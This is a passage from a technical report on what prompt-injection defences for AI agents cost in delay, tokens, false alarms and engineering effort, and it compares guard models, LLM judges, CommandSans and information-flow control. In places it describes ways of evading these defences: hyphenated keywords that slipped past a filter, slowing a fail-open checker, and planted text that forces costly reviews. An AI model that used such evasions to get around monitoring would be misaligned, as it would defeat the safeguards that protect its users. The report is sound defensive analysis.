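Ranking the defences by time gives a different order. Tool-Guard used 45% more tokens than the undefended agent but took 3.7 times as long, while Progent used 3.7 times as many tokens but took only 13% longer. A model can process many input tokens at once but generates output one token at a time, and delays add up when each call has to wait for the previous one. Tool-Guard makes several short calls in a row at each step, whereas Progent's extra tokens are probably mostly input.

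Progent's result matters because critics tend to judge the speed of hard limits by CaMeL. A policy check in ordinary code takes almost no time compared with a model call. The delay comes from the extra models and planning that some designs add around the check, and a team can choose a design with less of both. Progent's security was weaker, though, because attacks through tool descriptions still often succeeded.

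### LLM judges on five agents

*CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared defences on five agents that people can install, including OpenAI's Codex. One defence was a plain LLM judge, which classifies incoming text in a single call and runs on the same model as the agent. The table shows results with no defence and with the judge. The paper gives the delays without a unit, but they can only be seconds. ASPI is a benchmark in which the attack arrives in the user's reply to a clarifying question.

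| Agent | AgentDojo: seconds | AgentDojo: US dollars per run | ASPI: seconds | ASPI: judge's false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 9.4, then 9.4 | 0.0047, then 0.0047 | 8.3, then 7.1 | 9.7% |
| Codex | 12.8, then 15.5 | 0.0034, then 0.0032 | 7.2, then 6.0 | 9.7% |
| Pi | 7.1, then 7.3 | 0.0005, then 0.0004 | 8.7, then 5.9 | 9.7% |
| Hermes | 12.4, then 14.2 | 0.0069, then 0.0037 | 13.9, then 10.3 | 3.2% |
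| OpenClaw | 14.9, then 16.4 | 0.0094, then not given | 16.8, then 12.5 | 6.5% |

The judge raised no false alarms on AgentDojo. The false-alarm rates on ASPI are consistent with one to three false alarms among 31 harmless cases, so the differences between agents may be due to chance.

On these figures, a judge adds at most 21% to the delay, often makes the agent faster and can nearly halve the bill. It saves time and money when it detects an attack, because the software then blocks the text and the run may end before the agent has called its other tools. On harmless work, the judge only adds a call. Liang and colleagues warn that their totals combine the cost of checking with the savings from shortened runs.

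Their tests of the detectors without an agent are more useful for planning. Their own defence, CAITLYN, combines simple rules with two LLM calls and took 2.1 to 2.5 seconds per inspection. A set of fixed text patterns took under a millisecond but caught few attacks.

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The table below shows the main comparisons. The Gemini and Llama rows come from He and colleagues, the Qwen3-Max rows from Zhang and colleagues, the GPT-4o mini rows from Shi and colleagues, and the last row from Liang and colleagues. Times are averages per task. For GPT-4o mini, they are unweighted averages of the four AgentDojo suites.

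| Defence | Model | AgentDojo tasks | Seconds without and with the defence | Tokens or money without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attacked | 11.5, 32.4 (×2.8) | 12,700, 13,600 tokens, main agent only (×1.1) |
| AttriGuard | Qwen3-Max | Attacked, Workspace only | 26.4, 53.2 (×2.0) | – |
| IPIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attacked | 11.5, 102.9 (×9.0) | 12,700, 56,000 tokens, main agent only (×4.4) |
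| CaMeL | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attacked | 11.5, 165.5 (×14.4) | 12,700, 149,300 tokens, main agent only (×11.7) |
| CaMeL | Llama 3.3 70B | Attacked | 14.2, 105.4 (×7.4) | 23,200, 93,000 tokens, main agent only (×4.0) |
| AgentSentry | Qwen3-Max | Ordinary | 17.1, 38.0 (×2.2) | 4,654, 11,698 tokens (×2.5) |
| AgentSentry | Qwen3-Max | Attacked, Workspace only | 26.4, 50.1 (×1.9) | 13,797, 27,480 tokens (×2.0) |
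| Tool-Guard | GPT-4o mini | Ordinary | 6.9, 25.2 (×3.7) | 0.84, 1.22 million tokens for all tasks (×1.5) |
| Progent | GPT-4o mini | Ordinary | 6.9, 7.7 (×1.1) | 0.84, 3.07 million tokens for all tasks (×3.7) |
| DRIFT | GPT-4o mini | Ordinary | 6.9, 52.1 (×7.6) | 0.84, 3.45 million tokens for all tasks (×4.1) |
| Repeating the request | GPT-4o mini | Ordinary | – | 0.84, 2.98 million tokens for all tasks (×3.5) |
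| LLM judge | Same model as the agent | 250 attack cases | 7.1–14.9, 7.3–16.4 (×1.0–1.2) | 0.05–0.69, 0.04–0.47 US cents per run (×0.5–1.0) |

AgentSentry's lower multiple does not show that it is faster than Tool-Guard, because the undefended agent took 17.1 seconds per ordinary task with Qwen3-Max and only 6.9 with GPT-4o mini. A defence that added 10 seconds would have a multiple of 1.6 in the first experiment and 2.5 in the second.

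The measured overhead of even very simple methods varies between experiments. Repeating the user's request multiplied token use by 3.5 in the test by Shi and colleagues, but by 1.3 with Gemini and 1.8 with Llama in the test by He and colleagues, who call the method sandwiching. Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable, such as the finding that CaMeL took about five times as long as AttriGuard with Gemini. The absolute times are also dated, since several of the models were old by late 2026.

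### What makes a defence slow

The number of model calls alone predicts delay poorly. In Zhang and colleagues' runs under attack, two other defences, ProvSEEK and TraceAegis, made almost the same number of calls per task (16.6 and 16.4), but one took 54 seconds and the other 84. AttriGuard made fewer calls than AgentSentry and was slightly slower.

Output length explains part of this. With Gemini, CaMeL's main agent wrote 28 times as many tokens as the undefended agent but read only about 11 times as many. With Llama, it wrote 7 times as many and read 4 times as many. The delay rose more with Gemini, as one would expect if writing plans takes much of the time. CAITLYN keeps output short by having its judge return only a one-word verdict and a confidence score.

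When two checks run one after the other, their delays add up, but when they run in parallel, the user waits only for the slower one. The provider bills for both either way. CAITLYN's two LLM calls run in parallel. In one set of measurements, a version with only the first call took 2.38 seconds and cost $0.00025 per inspection, and a version with only the second took 2.71 seconds and cost $0.00075. Together they cost $0.001, exactly the sum, but took 5.17 seconds instead of the expected 2.7 or so. Liang and colleagues caution that delay changes with the load on the provider, and the same defence took 2.1 to 2.5 seconds in their other test.

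A filter that runs alongside the agent, as WebAgentGuard's does, delays the user only if its check takes longer than the agent's next step, and then only by the difference. With a 4-second step, a 2.5-second check adds no delay and a 6-second check adds 2 seconds. An action reviewer can't avoid adding delay this way, because it can't start until the agent has proposed an action.

Longer contexts cost more than they first seem to, because the agent reads its whole context again at every step. Suppose a defence adds k tokens after each tool result. After the first result, the model reads k extra tokens, after the second 2k, and so on. Over n results, the total is

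k + 2k + … + nk = k × n(n + 1) / 2

A 100-token reminder after each of 20 tool results therefore adds 21,000 input tokens to the task. AgentDojo's tasks are much shorter, so this can't explain why token use more than tripled when Shi and colleagues repeated the request. The agent may also have taken more steps.

Prompt caching makes repeated input cheaper. The provider stores its processing of the start of a prompt and reuses it when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. CAITLYN therefore puts the judge's long instructions first and the text to inspect last, so after the first call, the provider charges full price only for the new text.

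Some filters save time by shortening the context. *MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) describes one that makes no extra calls to a language model. It splits a document into short passages, converts the passages and the user's question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and keeps the passages that best match the question and one another. *MINE* reports that this filter had the lowest delay of the defences compared on documents averaging 4,032 words. About one sentence in each document was enough to answer the question, so the filter could discard nearly everything else. If a user wanted a summary of the whole document, the filter would discard most of the text needed for it.

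The choice of model can affect expense more than all of this. Liang and colleagues ran CAITLYN and the OpenCode agent on nine different models, using the same model for both each time. The average case cost $0.0002 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and $0.0844 with Claude Fable 5, about 420 times as much, while the attack success rate never exceeded 3.3% with any model. These figures include the agent's own work, and the cheaper model completed fewer of the safe tasks (49% against 55%). But a team that uses an expensive model for its agent has no obvious reason to use the same one for routine checks.

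### Checking quickly first

A team can reduce the delay with a cascade, in which a fast check examines everything and a slow one examines only what the fast one flags. Auto mode's two stages work this way.

- **Guard model alone:** At 50 milliseconds per check, it adds 1 second.
- **LLM judge alone:** At 6 seconds per check, it adds 120 seconds.
- **Cascade:** If the guard model sends 8.5% of the checks on to the judge, the two together add about 11 seconds.

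The 8.5% is the share of harmless actions that auto mode's first stage flagged in March 2026. The times are illustrative. Auto mode's first stage is a language model, which would normally take more than 50 milliseconds.

To derive the general formula, let n be the number of checks, t1 the time for a fast check, t2 the time for a slow one and p the share that the fast check flags. All n checks go through the first stage, which takes n × t1. On average, n × p of them continue to the second stage, which takes another n × p × t2. The total is

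n × t1 + n × p × t2 = n(t1 + p × t2)

In the example, this is 20 × (0.05 + 0.085 × 6) = 20 × 0.56 = 11.2 seconds, of which the judge accounts for 10.2. A guard model that was twice as fast would save half a second per task, while one that flagged half as many harmless items would save 5.1 seconds, so a low false positive rate in the first stage of a cascade matters more than speed.

The formula gives an average, but the delay varies enough between tasks for users to notice. If the checks are independent, about 17% of tasks involve no call to the judge and are delayed by only 1 second. About one task in twelve involves four or more calls and is delayed by at least 25 seconds. An attacker can increase the delay by planting text that always trips the guard model. If all 20 checks go to the judge, the cascade adds 121 seconds, slightly more than the judge alone.

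A cascade saves time on ordinary work only if the first stage can clear harmless items. CAITLYN's rules block obvious attacks at once and send everything else to the language model. The rules flagged none of the harmless texts in the tests, so all of them needed the slow check. This is safer because the fast stage never gives final approval, whereas in the illustrative cascade, an attack that the guard model passes never reaches the judge.

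The other way to save time is to review fewer actions. In OpenAI's figures for Codex, the sandbox left 720 of 10,000 actions for the reviewer. At that rate, an agent taking 20 actions would need 1.4 reviews on average, so a 6-second judge would add an average of under 9 seconds, even without a first stage.

The same formula gives the added expense if prices replace times. At CAITLYN's price of $0.001 per inspection, 20 inspections would cost $0.02, more than twice the highest average cost of an AgentDojo run with CAITLYN, including the agent. The low totals in those tests are therefore a poor guide to the cost of an agent that reads dozens of documents for one task.

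### A missed target

A delay of 50 milliseconds for a guard model is realistic only on suitable hardware. AgentGuard is a Python library that inspects messages between agents with a DeBERTa guard model and a set of rules. Its *Latency and deployment modes* page gives a design target of finishing 95% of inspections within 15 milliseconds. On an ordinary processor, the developers measured about 2 to 3 seconds, or 130 to 200 times the target. Elsewhere, the same page gives a figure of about 1 second, which is still more than 60 times the target.

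At 2 seconds per check, the guard model in the example above would add 40 seconds to the task instead of 1. It would still be three times as fast as the LLM judge, but the cascade would take about 50 seconds instead of 11. The developers kept the 15-millisecond goal for graphics processors and for checks that run in the background, but they give no measurement that meets it. Their documentation accepts the slow version for offline work and low traffic. For busier systems, it offers several ways out:

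- **Rules only:** The software skips the guard model and relies on patterns and permissions.
- **A graphics processor:** The guard model runs faster, but the team has to rent or buy the hardware.
- **Deferred checks:** The software delivers the message at once and quarantines it later if the guard model rates it as high-risk.
- **Fewer checks:** The team inspects only tool results and messages to agents that face the outside world.

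Deferred checking removes the visible delay but also much of the protection. If the agent has already sent an email when the guard model flags the message that prompted it, quarantining that message doesn't unsend the email. The method suits content that will sit unread for a while, such as a document added to a search index overnight.

If an agent waits for the check, its developers have to decide how long it should wait and what it should do if no verdict arrives. CAITLYN lets content through by default if an inspection fails or times out, so that a fault in the defence doesn't stop the agent. But Claude Code denies the action if Anthropic's server returns no verdict. If a defence lets content through when a check times out, an attacker who can slow the checker down can get past it.

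### Who pays

Users experience the delay, but several parties can bear the expense. A team that runs its own guard model pays for the hardware even if no attack occurs. A team that uses an LLM judge through a provider's API pays by the token, so its bill grows with every tool call. The model's maker pays for training, which customers fund only indirectly through the price of the model.

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the tokens that auto mode's classifier uses. The company says the classifier adds a small number of tokens per tool call but gives no figure. It announced the change together with its decision to make auto mode the default on these plans, so that users would not pay for a check they had not chosen. Anthropic planned to extend both changes to Enterprise customers and to people who use its models through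 its API or a cloud provider. That would matter more to customers who pay by the token, because each check would otherwise add to their bill.

Shifting the charge for checks from customers to the vendor changes who has a reason to save money, though the checks cost just as much to run. A customer who pays for each check can save by turning checks off, whereas a vendor that pays has a reason to make them cheaper, perhaps by using a smaller model or exempting more actions from review. Customers would then have to watch for a loss of accuracy, which is harder to notice than a higher bill.

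Automated checks can also save time if the alternative is asking a person for permission. If a permission prompt goes unanswered for ten minutes because the user is away from her desk, the delay is as long as a hundred checks by a 6-second judge, although she can do something else in the meantime. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise users who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, but these users chose auto mode and may have been more productive anyway.

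Attackers can also try to drive up the cost of running a defence. CAITLYN has a second, slower part that uses language models to write new detection rules after an attack gets through. In one experiment, it used about 105,000 tokens to produce four usable rules. By default, the software waits an hour between these runs and allows at most ten a day, so that a flood of attacks can't run up large costs.

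## False alarms and lost quality in ordinary work

Attacks are rare in most people's work, so a defence mostly handles harmless text. Its mistakes on that text can cause users more trouble than the attacks it stops would have.

### From a 1% error rate to a hundred false alarms

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 tool results carries an attack. A detector has a recall of 95%, which means that it flags 95% of attacks, and a false positive rate of 1%. Out of 10,000 results, it flags an average of 0.95 attacks and about 100 harmless results, or 105 false alarms for each attack it catches. If p is the share of results that carry an attack, r the recall and f the false positive rate, the general formula is

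false alarms per attack caught = f(1 − p) / (r × p)

Fewer than 1% of this detector's alarms are real, but on a benchmark where half the items contain attacks, 99% would be. Better recall barely helps, since catching every attack would only reduce the number of false alarms per attack caught from 105 to 100. To raise only one false alarm per attack caught, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 10,500.

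The attack rate here is an assumption, and it varies between products. If 1 in 100 messages to a public support inbox carried an attack, the same detector would raise only about one false alarm per attack caught. At the original rate, a user whose agent reads 50 results a day would see a real attack about once in 200 days and would dismiss about 100 false alarms in that time, one every other day.

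If each check independently has a false-alarm rate of f, the chance of at least one false alarm in a session of n checks is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Anthropic reported a rate of 8.5% for the first stage of auto mode alone and 0.4% for its two stages together. Over 50 checks, about 99% of sessions would have a false alarm at the 8.5% rate, and about 18% at the 0.4% rate. When auto mode blocks an action, it usually lets the agent try another way instead of interrupting the user.

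Small tests, such as the 31 harmless cases in one of the CAITLYN experiments, can't show that a detector's false-alarm rate is low enough. Even a detector that raises no false alarms on 1,500 harmless items could have a true false-alarm rate of 0.2%, which would mean about 20 false alarms per attack in the first example.

### Guard models on harmless text

Early guard models treated certain words as signs of an attack. Li and Liu (2024) built a test called NotInject to measure this in *InjecGuard*. They found words that are much more common in attacks than in ordinary requests, such as "ignore", and had GPT-4o mini write harmless sentences with one, two or three of them. The 339 sentences include questions such as whether a programmer can ignore a warning in her code.

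In one study, Meta's first Prompt Guard flagged 99% of the harmless sentences, and Protect AI's second detector flagged 43%. Llama Guard 3, a general safety model, flagged only one harmless sentence but caught 28% of the attacks.

Li and Liu reduced false alarms in their own detector, InjecGuard. They tested it on each entry in its vocabulary separately, reasoning that no single word can be an attack. They then generated 1,000 harmless sentences from the words it flagged and added them to the training data before retraining it. Its false positive rate on NotInject fell from 36% to 13%, and it caught slightly more attacks than before.

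Some newer guards raise few false alarms on NotInject. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard and WildGuard flagged fewer than 1% of the sentences with one trigger word and about 3% of those with three. Another guard, Granite, flagged nearly 11% of the sentences with three.

However, a good score on NotInject is weak evidence of how a detector will perform on the text an agent reads. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026; not the co-author of *InjecGuard*) tested 15 detectors on harmless tool results. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, with no attacks and no language model, and recorded 339 results. Liu did the same with τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline, and counted a task as stopped if the detector flagged any of its results.

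The last two columns of the table show how many attacks some of the detectors caught after Liu set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless items. BIPIA is a benchmark of injections in emails, tables and code.

| Detector | Ordinary text flagged | AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | τ-bench results flagged | AgentDojo attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
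| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 5.8% | 31.9% | 53.6% | 4.8% | 9.5% | 36.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 37.7% |

PIGuard gave the same scores as InjecGuard on every input Liu tried, so the retraining for NotInject didn't prevent false alarms on tool results. One banking tool returns only a short message that the password has been updated, and PIGuard gave that message the maximum attack score. A higher threshold would avoid most such errors, but PIGuard would then miss nearly every AgentDojo attack. PIGuard's high score on the BIPIA benchmark probably comes from its training data, in which Liu found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs.

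False alarm rates on ordinary prose predicted those on tool results poorly. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but nearly a third of AgentDojo's tool results. The detectors' false alarm rates were more consistent between the two agent benchmarks. A team can use Liu's method on its own agent before deployment, because recording harmless tool results requires no attacks.

The false alarms also tended to fall on the same tasks. AgentDojo's tasks had about 3.5 results each, so if Prompt Guard 1's errors had been independent, the same error rate would have stopped about 74% of tasks instead of 54%. In a product, some users might never see a false alarm, while someone who often uses a tool that triggers them would see one every time they used it.

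False alarms also depend on the user's profession, so a guard model that suits an office assistant may be useless to a security team. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 model flagged none of Liu's harmless AgentDojo or τ-bench results, but in *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) it flagged 21.3% of 2,386 harmless security documents that quote or discuss attacks. A much simpler word-based classifier flagged 51.9% of them.

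In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) found a similar problem in a detector that flagged about a third of harmless security-related prompts from public collections, despite an F1 score above 0.98. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. They tried every threshold on the three detectors they had trained, and none kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging at most 10% of these prompts. They chose the prompts to provoke errors, so these results don't estimate a product's false-alarm rate.

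Shire and Kim also added harmless look-alikes to the training data. This nearly eliminated false alarms on test prompts written in the same style, but many remained on the public test prompts.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, had more success with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal state while it processes text. They found that the standard test for probes is too easy, because a probe can almost pass it using only the length of a text and its position in the conversation. Ordinary probes flagged 92% to 98% of harmless text formatted like an injection. Probes trained on such text, and on copies of attacked conversations with the injection removed, flagged 3% to 16% of it in applications seen during training and still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. In new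 applications, false alarms stayed rare, but detection varied with the model and the threshold.

A large model used as a detector can also raise too many false alarms. In tests on web pages in *BrowseSafe++* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest false positive rate of the frontier models, at 3.8% to 4.8% depending on page format. If a user's pages resembled those in the test, an agent that read 50 pages per session would encounter at least one false alarm in 85% to 92% of sessions. Llama 3.1 8B also had low false positive rates, but its F1 score was at most 0.26.

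### Lost tasks in a browser

WebAgentGuard, which checks web pages in parallel with the agent, raised no false alarms on its designers' synthetic pages. Chen and colleagues also tested it on popular real websites, with and without fake pop-ups. Their accuracy, precision and recall figures imply that it flagged about 8% of the clean pages.

At that rate, a task that visits 5 pages has a 34% chance of at least one false alarm, and one that visits 15 pages has a 71% chance. The actual loss depends on the site and on what happens after an alarm. Chen and colleagues ran several agents on WebArena, a benchmark of ordinary tasks on simulated websites, with no attacks. The guard slightly reduced the share of tasks completed on both sites they tested, more on the shopping site than on the map site. They attribute the difference to the longer sequences of dependent steps in shopping tasks, where one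 interruption can undo the earlier work.

In another version of the test, a user confirmed at the first alarm that the flagged page was safe, and the agent then continued, which recovered part of the loss. But every page in the test was harmless, so confirming was always right. In real use, someone who confirms that a poisoned page is safe may expose the agent to the attack for the rest of the task.

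### Removing instructions instead of blocking text

Most guard models classify a whole document or a long segment of it, so one suspicious sentence can make the agent lose all the text around it. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that removes only the words addressed to an AI system. The filter doesn't check whether an instruction is malicious, because tool output should not normally contain instructions to the agent.

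The filter is a fine-tuned version of XLM-RoBERTa, a language model with 279 million parameters that labels text instead of generating it. It marks each token that belongs to an instruction to an AI system, and the software deletes the marked tokens before the agent reads the result. Because the model can't carry out instructions, an attacker can't simply order it to ignore the injection.

GPT-4 created the training data by marking the instructions in 4,000 samples from two public datasets of tool use and instruction following. One sample is an email with instructions for its human recipient to post an application and make a payment, followed by a sentence instructing his email assistant to send his bank statements to a stranger. GPT-4 marked only the sentence for the assistant. The training data for a second version, CommandSans*, also includes 5,431 artificial tool results that contain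 attacks.

Das and colleagues compared both versions on AgentDojo with a detector that stops the agent when it finds an injection. Each cell gives benign utility, then attack success rate.

| Agent's model | No defence | Blocking detector | CommandSans | CommandSans* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.1%, 34.7% | 7.2%, 0% | 74.2%, 5.8% | 77.3%, 3.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.7%, 5.0% | 8.3%, 0% | 84.5%, 1.2% | 84.5%, 0.7% |
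| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4%, 16.0% | 9.3%, 0% | 68.0%, 2.5% | 74.2%, 0.8% |

The blocking detector made the agent almost useless, but this result may not be typical. The detector appears to be the same Sentinel model that flagged 0.9% of harmless AgentDojo results in Liu's test and would have stopped only 3.1% of tasks there. The two teams may have given it different text or used different settings. CommandSans's advantage over a well-configured detector could therefore be much smaller than the one in the table.

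The CommandSans paper reports that its filter does not impair the agent. With GPT-4o, the agent completed more tasks when the filter was on, but with Gemini and the first version of the filter, it completed 11 fewer of the 97 tasks. Some of these differences may be due to chance.

Another of their tests shows lost text more directly. They inserted an instruction into a passage, ran CommandSans on it and compared the output with the clean original. The two matched exactly in 82% of cases. In the rest, the filter had left some of the injection or removed something else. Most of these errors must have been small, because the average similarity was about 95%.

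Deleting instructions doesn't always remove the attack. On BIPIA, CommandSans reduced the attack success rate from 68.5% to 5.5% for questions about emails, but only from 35.5% to 35.0% for questions about code. The filter removed the instructions and left the malicious code that came with them. In a test with human attackers, who could see which parts of their emails the filter removed, some succeeded by putting hyphens inside key words, and one by describing his demand as a third party's compliance rules. Training the filter on text with random characters inserted stopped the hyphen attacks.

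The design also assumes that the user never wants the agent to follow instructions in a tool result. If a colleague addresses a to-do list to the user's assistant, CommandSans would presumably delete it. *PARSE* (2026) raises the possibility that the filter could also misread professional documents, mistaking "shall" in a contract or a phrase such as "management directs" for an instruction to the agent, but does not test this.

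### What security and utility scores miss

Even careful tests can miss removed text. *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (University of Illinois, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a Spanish translation of some product reviews. One review tells the reader to ignore the others and say that the product is terrible. The model can obey this instruction, translate it with the rest, or leave it out. An attack success rate treats the last two outcomes as equally secure. A utility check may also pass both, because a translation with a missing sentence still reads well.

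*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces SecFid, a benchmark that distinguishes these outcomes. In one task, the model must list every university named in a document. The document names two, and the researchers insert a question about which state Stanford University is in.

- **Executed:** The model answers the question, so "California" appears in the output.
- **Processed:** The model treats the question as part of the document and adds Stanford to the list.
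- **Ignored:** The model lists only the original two.

SecFid's 1,168 examples cover extracting names, counting names, translating and editing. In the counting tasks, the answer rises by one if the model processes the inserted text. For translation and editing, software measures whether the output is closer in meaning to a reference version that includes the inserted text or to one that doesn't.

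Security is the share of outputs in which the model did not execute the inserted question, and fidelity is the share in which it did not ignore the inserted text. None of the 48 tested combinations of models, defences and reasoning settings scored high on both measures. Of the defences in the table, SecAlign trains the model, while DefensiveTokens adds a few specially optimised tokens to the input.

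| Model | Defence | Security | Fidelity | Processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 47.8% | 96.5% | 57.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | SecAlign | 99.3% | 71.0% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 50.9% | 92.3% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SecAlign | 99.3% | 73.9% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DefensiveTokens | 98.1% | 46.3% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 63.4% | 90.4% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 74.0% | 83.2% | – |
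| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 85.2% | 67.7% | – |

The comparison between SecAlign and DefensiveTokens is the most useful result, because the two are almost equally secure and a team that compared only attack success rates would have no reason to prefer SecAlign. Hermon and colleagues looked at the 574 examples in which undefended Llama 3.1 8B had executed the question. With SecAlign, the model processed the text in 54% of them and ignored it in 37%. With DefensiveTokens, it processed the text in 27% and ignored it in 60%.

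The fidelity scores are an unclear guide to the trade-off. An output counts against fidelity only if it matches the version without the inserted text, so a hijacked or garbled output often counts as faithful. Undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 92.3% for fidelity but processed the inserted text in only half of its outputs. SecAlign lowered fidelity by 18 points but raised the share of outputs that processed the inserted text by 17 points. For someone who wants a complete translation, SecAlign was probably an improvement.

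The highest reasoning setting raised security by an average of 12.6 points and barely changed fidelity. Wording mattered more than reasoning. With a plain question, the models processed the text without executing it 73% of the time. With an added order to disregard the task, they ignored the text in 28% to 30% of cases, depending on the wording.

Further training recovered much of the lost text. The SecAlign version of Llama 3.1 8B was then trained to prefer processing suspicious text to ignoring it, and ignoring it to executing it. The training examples covered extraction, counting and translation, and all the editing tasks were kept for the test. On these, the share of outputs that ignored the text fell from 53.5% to 16.8%, while the share that executed it stayed around 1%. So a model can learn to keep suspicious text without executing it, at least when the attacks resemble those in SecFid.

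Hermon and colleagues also tried 252 tasks in which an agent finds the inserted text in a tool result. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash all scored 100% for security, with fidelity of 53%, 67% and 73%. The researchers conclude that the trade-off between security and fidelity persists. But all three models beat undefended Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 72% for security and 44% for fidelity, so a team switching from Llama to any of them wouldn't have to give up one for the other. Even the best of the three still lost the text in more than a quarter of the tasks.

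The benchmark also used attacks fixed in advance, so it doesn't show how either score would change under an adaptive attack. Every example contains an inserted question, usually worded like an attack, so the fidelity scores don't estimate how often a defence damages ordinary documents. Many users would also be happy for an editor to drop a line that claims to override the system. The models tested are older, and Anthropic has since released several versions of Claude.

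### What a wrong alarm costs the user

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a contract. One clause says that the office assistant must forward all notices to the landlord's solicitor, and a guard model wrongly flags this as an instruction to the agent. The loss to the user depends on how the software responds to the flag.

| Response | Cost when the alarm is wrong | Does she notice? | When the alarm is right |
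|---|---|---|---|
| Block the document | She gets no summary | Yes | The attack doesn't reach the model |
| Warn the model | Usually little, but the model may discount the clause | Rarely | The model may still follow the attack |
| Remove the passage | The summary omits an obligation | Often not | The attack is gone if the filter found all of it |
| Ask the user | A few seconds, or a stalled task if she is away | Yes | The result depends on her judgement |
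| Let the agent retry | Extra time and tokens, or the task if there is no other way | Rarely | The agent may find a safe way or try another harmful one |

Blocking causes the most visible disruption, but the user knows that something went wrong and can open the contract herself. A missing clause is worse if she relies on the summary. The software could show a notice when it removes something and let her restore it, but she would then have another alert to read.

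Adding a warning, as Claude Code's probes do, keeps the whole document available. This suits a model that already resists most injections, but it is weak protection for one that often follows injected instructions.

Retrying works better after a refused action than after a refused document. A guard model will normally give the same text the same score, so the agent has to change something before it retries. An agent that isn't allowed to send an email can save a draft instead, but an agent that isn't allowed to read a contract can't find a different version of it. With hard limits, one cautious decision can also restrict the agent for the rest of the run, because the context may stay labelled as untrusted.

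Hermon and colleagues give a formula for choosing between keeping and dropping a suspicious passage. Let α be the probability that it is an attack, S the cost of a successful attack and F the cost of losing harmless text. Keeping the passage has an expected cost of α × S, and dropping it costs (1 − α) × F. Dropping is cheaper when

α > F / (F + S)

A translation service should drop only the most suspicious passages because missing text makes a translation much less useful, whereas an agent that makes payments should drop text on much weaker evidence.

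In this section's first example, only 0.94% of alarms were real. At that rate, dropping flagged text makes sense only if an attack costs at least 105 times as much as a lost passage. If an attack costs $500 and a lost passage $10, keeping the text costs an average of $4.71 per alarm, compared with $9.91 for dropping it.

Asking the user is a much better option if each question costs 50 cents of her time and she always answers correctly. But if she approved 86% of real attacks, the rate at which Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands, the average cost per alarm would rise to about $4.60, only slightly less than the cost of ignoring the alarm. These figures assume that the agent follows every injection it reads. If it followed only 1 in 100, ignoring the alarm would cost about 5 cents on average, so a 50-cent question would cost more than it saved.

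## How much engineering work defences demand

Delay and false alarms burden a team every time its agent runs, but most of the engineering work comes before launch. More work follows whenever a tool, a model or a business partner changes. The amount of work depends on how much the team has to specify about its own systems for the defence to function.

| Defence | What the team builds | What it keeps current | What happens if it doesn't |
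|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | A call to the filter for each tool result, a threshold and a response to alarms | The threshold | More missed attacks or more false alarms |
| Action reviewer | A check before each tool call and a list of trusted destinations | The list | The reviewer blocks a new partner or still trusts a former one |
| Information-flow control | Labels for every data source and a policy for every tool | Both, for every tool | Data travels under the wrong label |

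### Filters and reviewers

A filter needs about the same code whether the agent has 4 tools or 40, because every result can pass through one function. Choosing the threshold takes more care. The team should repeat a test like Liu's, on harmless tool results, whenever it changes the filter or adds a tool with unusual output.

*PolicyGuard* (2026) gives a rare measurement of configuration effort. The tool it describes keeps private data from reaching a coding agent's model. It isn't a defence against injection, but operators configure it much like an LLM judge, by describing in plain language what to block. Its developers spent about 15 minutes refining their description and added 10 lines. The same description gave a blocking rate of 86.4% with one language model and 96.5% with another, so a team that changes models has to test again.

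A team that deploys an action reviewer has to tell it what is normal for the company. An upload to the company's own storage may differ from an upload to an attacker's only in the address, so the team lists the company's code repositories, storage and partner services. This list grows with the number of partners, not the number of tools. If the team leaves out a legitimate destination, the reviewer will probably refuse an upload and somebody will complain. Nobody will complain if an entry is too broad, such as a whole public file-sharing site, even though it also covers any account that an attacker opens there.

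### Three items for each of 40 tools

Information-flow control takes more work because the software has to know where each tool's data comes from and what each tool may do with it. Microsoft has released an MCP gateway that handles this for tools whose makers supply no labels. It sits between the agent and its MCP servers, the programs that provide the tools. According to Microsoft, a team that connects a new server has to supply three things for each tool:

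1. An output schema, which is a formal description of the fields in the tool's result. With it, the software can label an email's date and its body separately.
2. A Python function that works out the labels on the result from the labels on the inputs.
3. A policy that allows the call, denies it or asks the user. The team can write one in Rego, the rule language of the open-source policy engine Open Policy Agent, or assign a built-in policy.

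An agent with 40 tools therefore needs up to 40 × 3 = 120 items. Four typical MCP servers would be enough to reach 40 tools, since *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) counted 98,291 tools on 4,838 servers, with a median of 11 per server.

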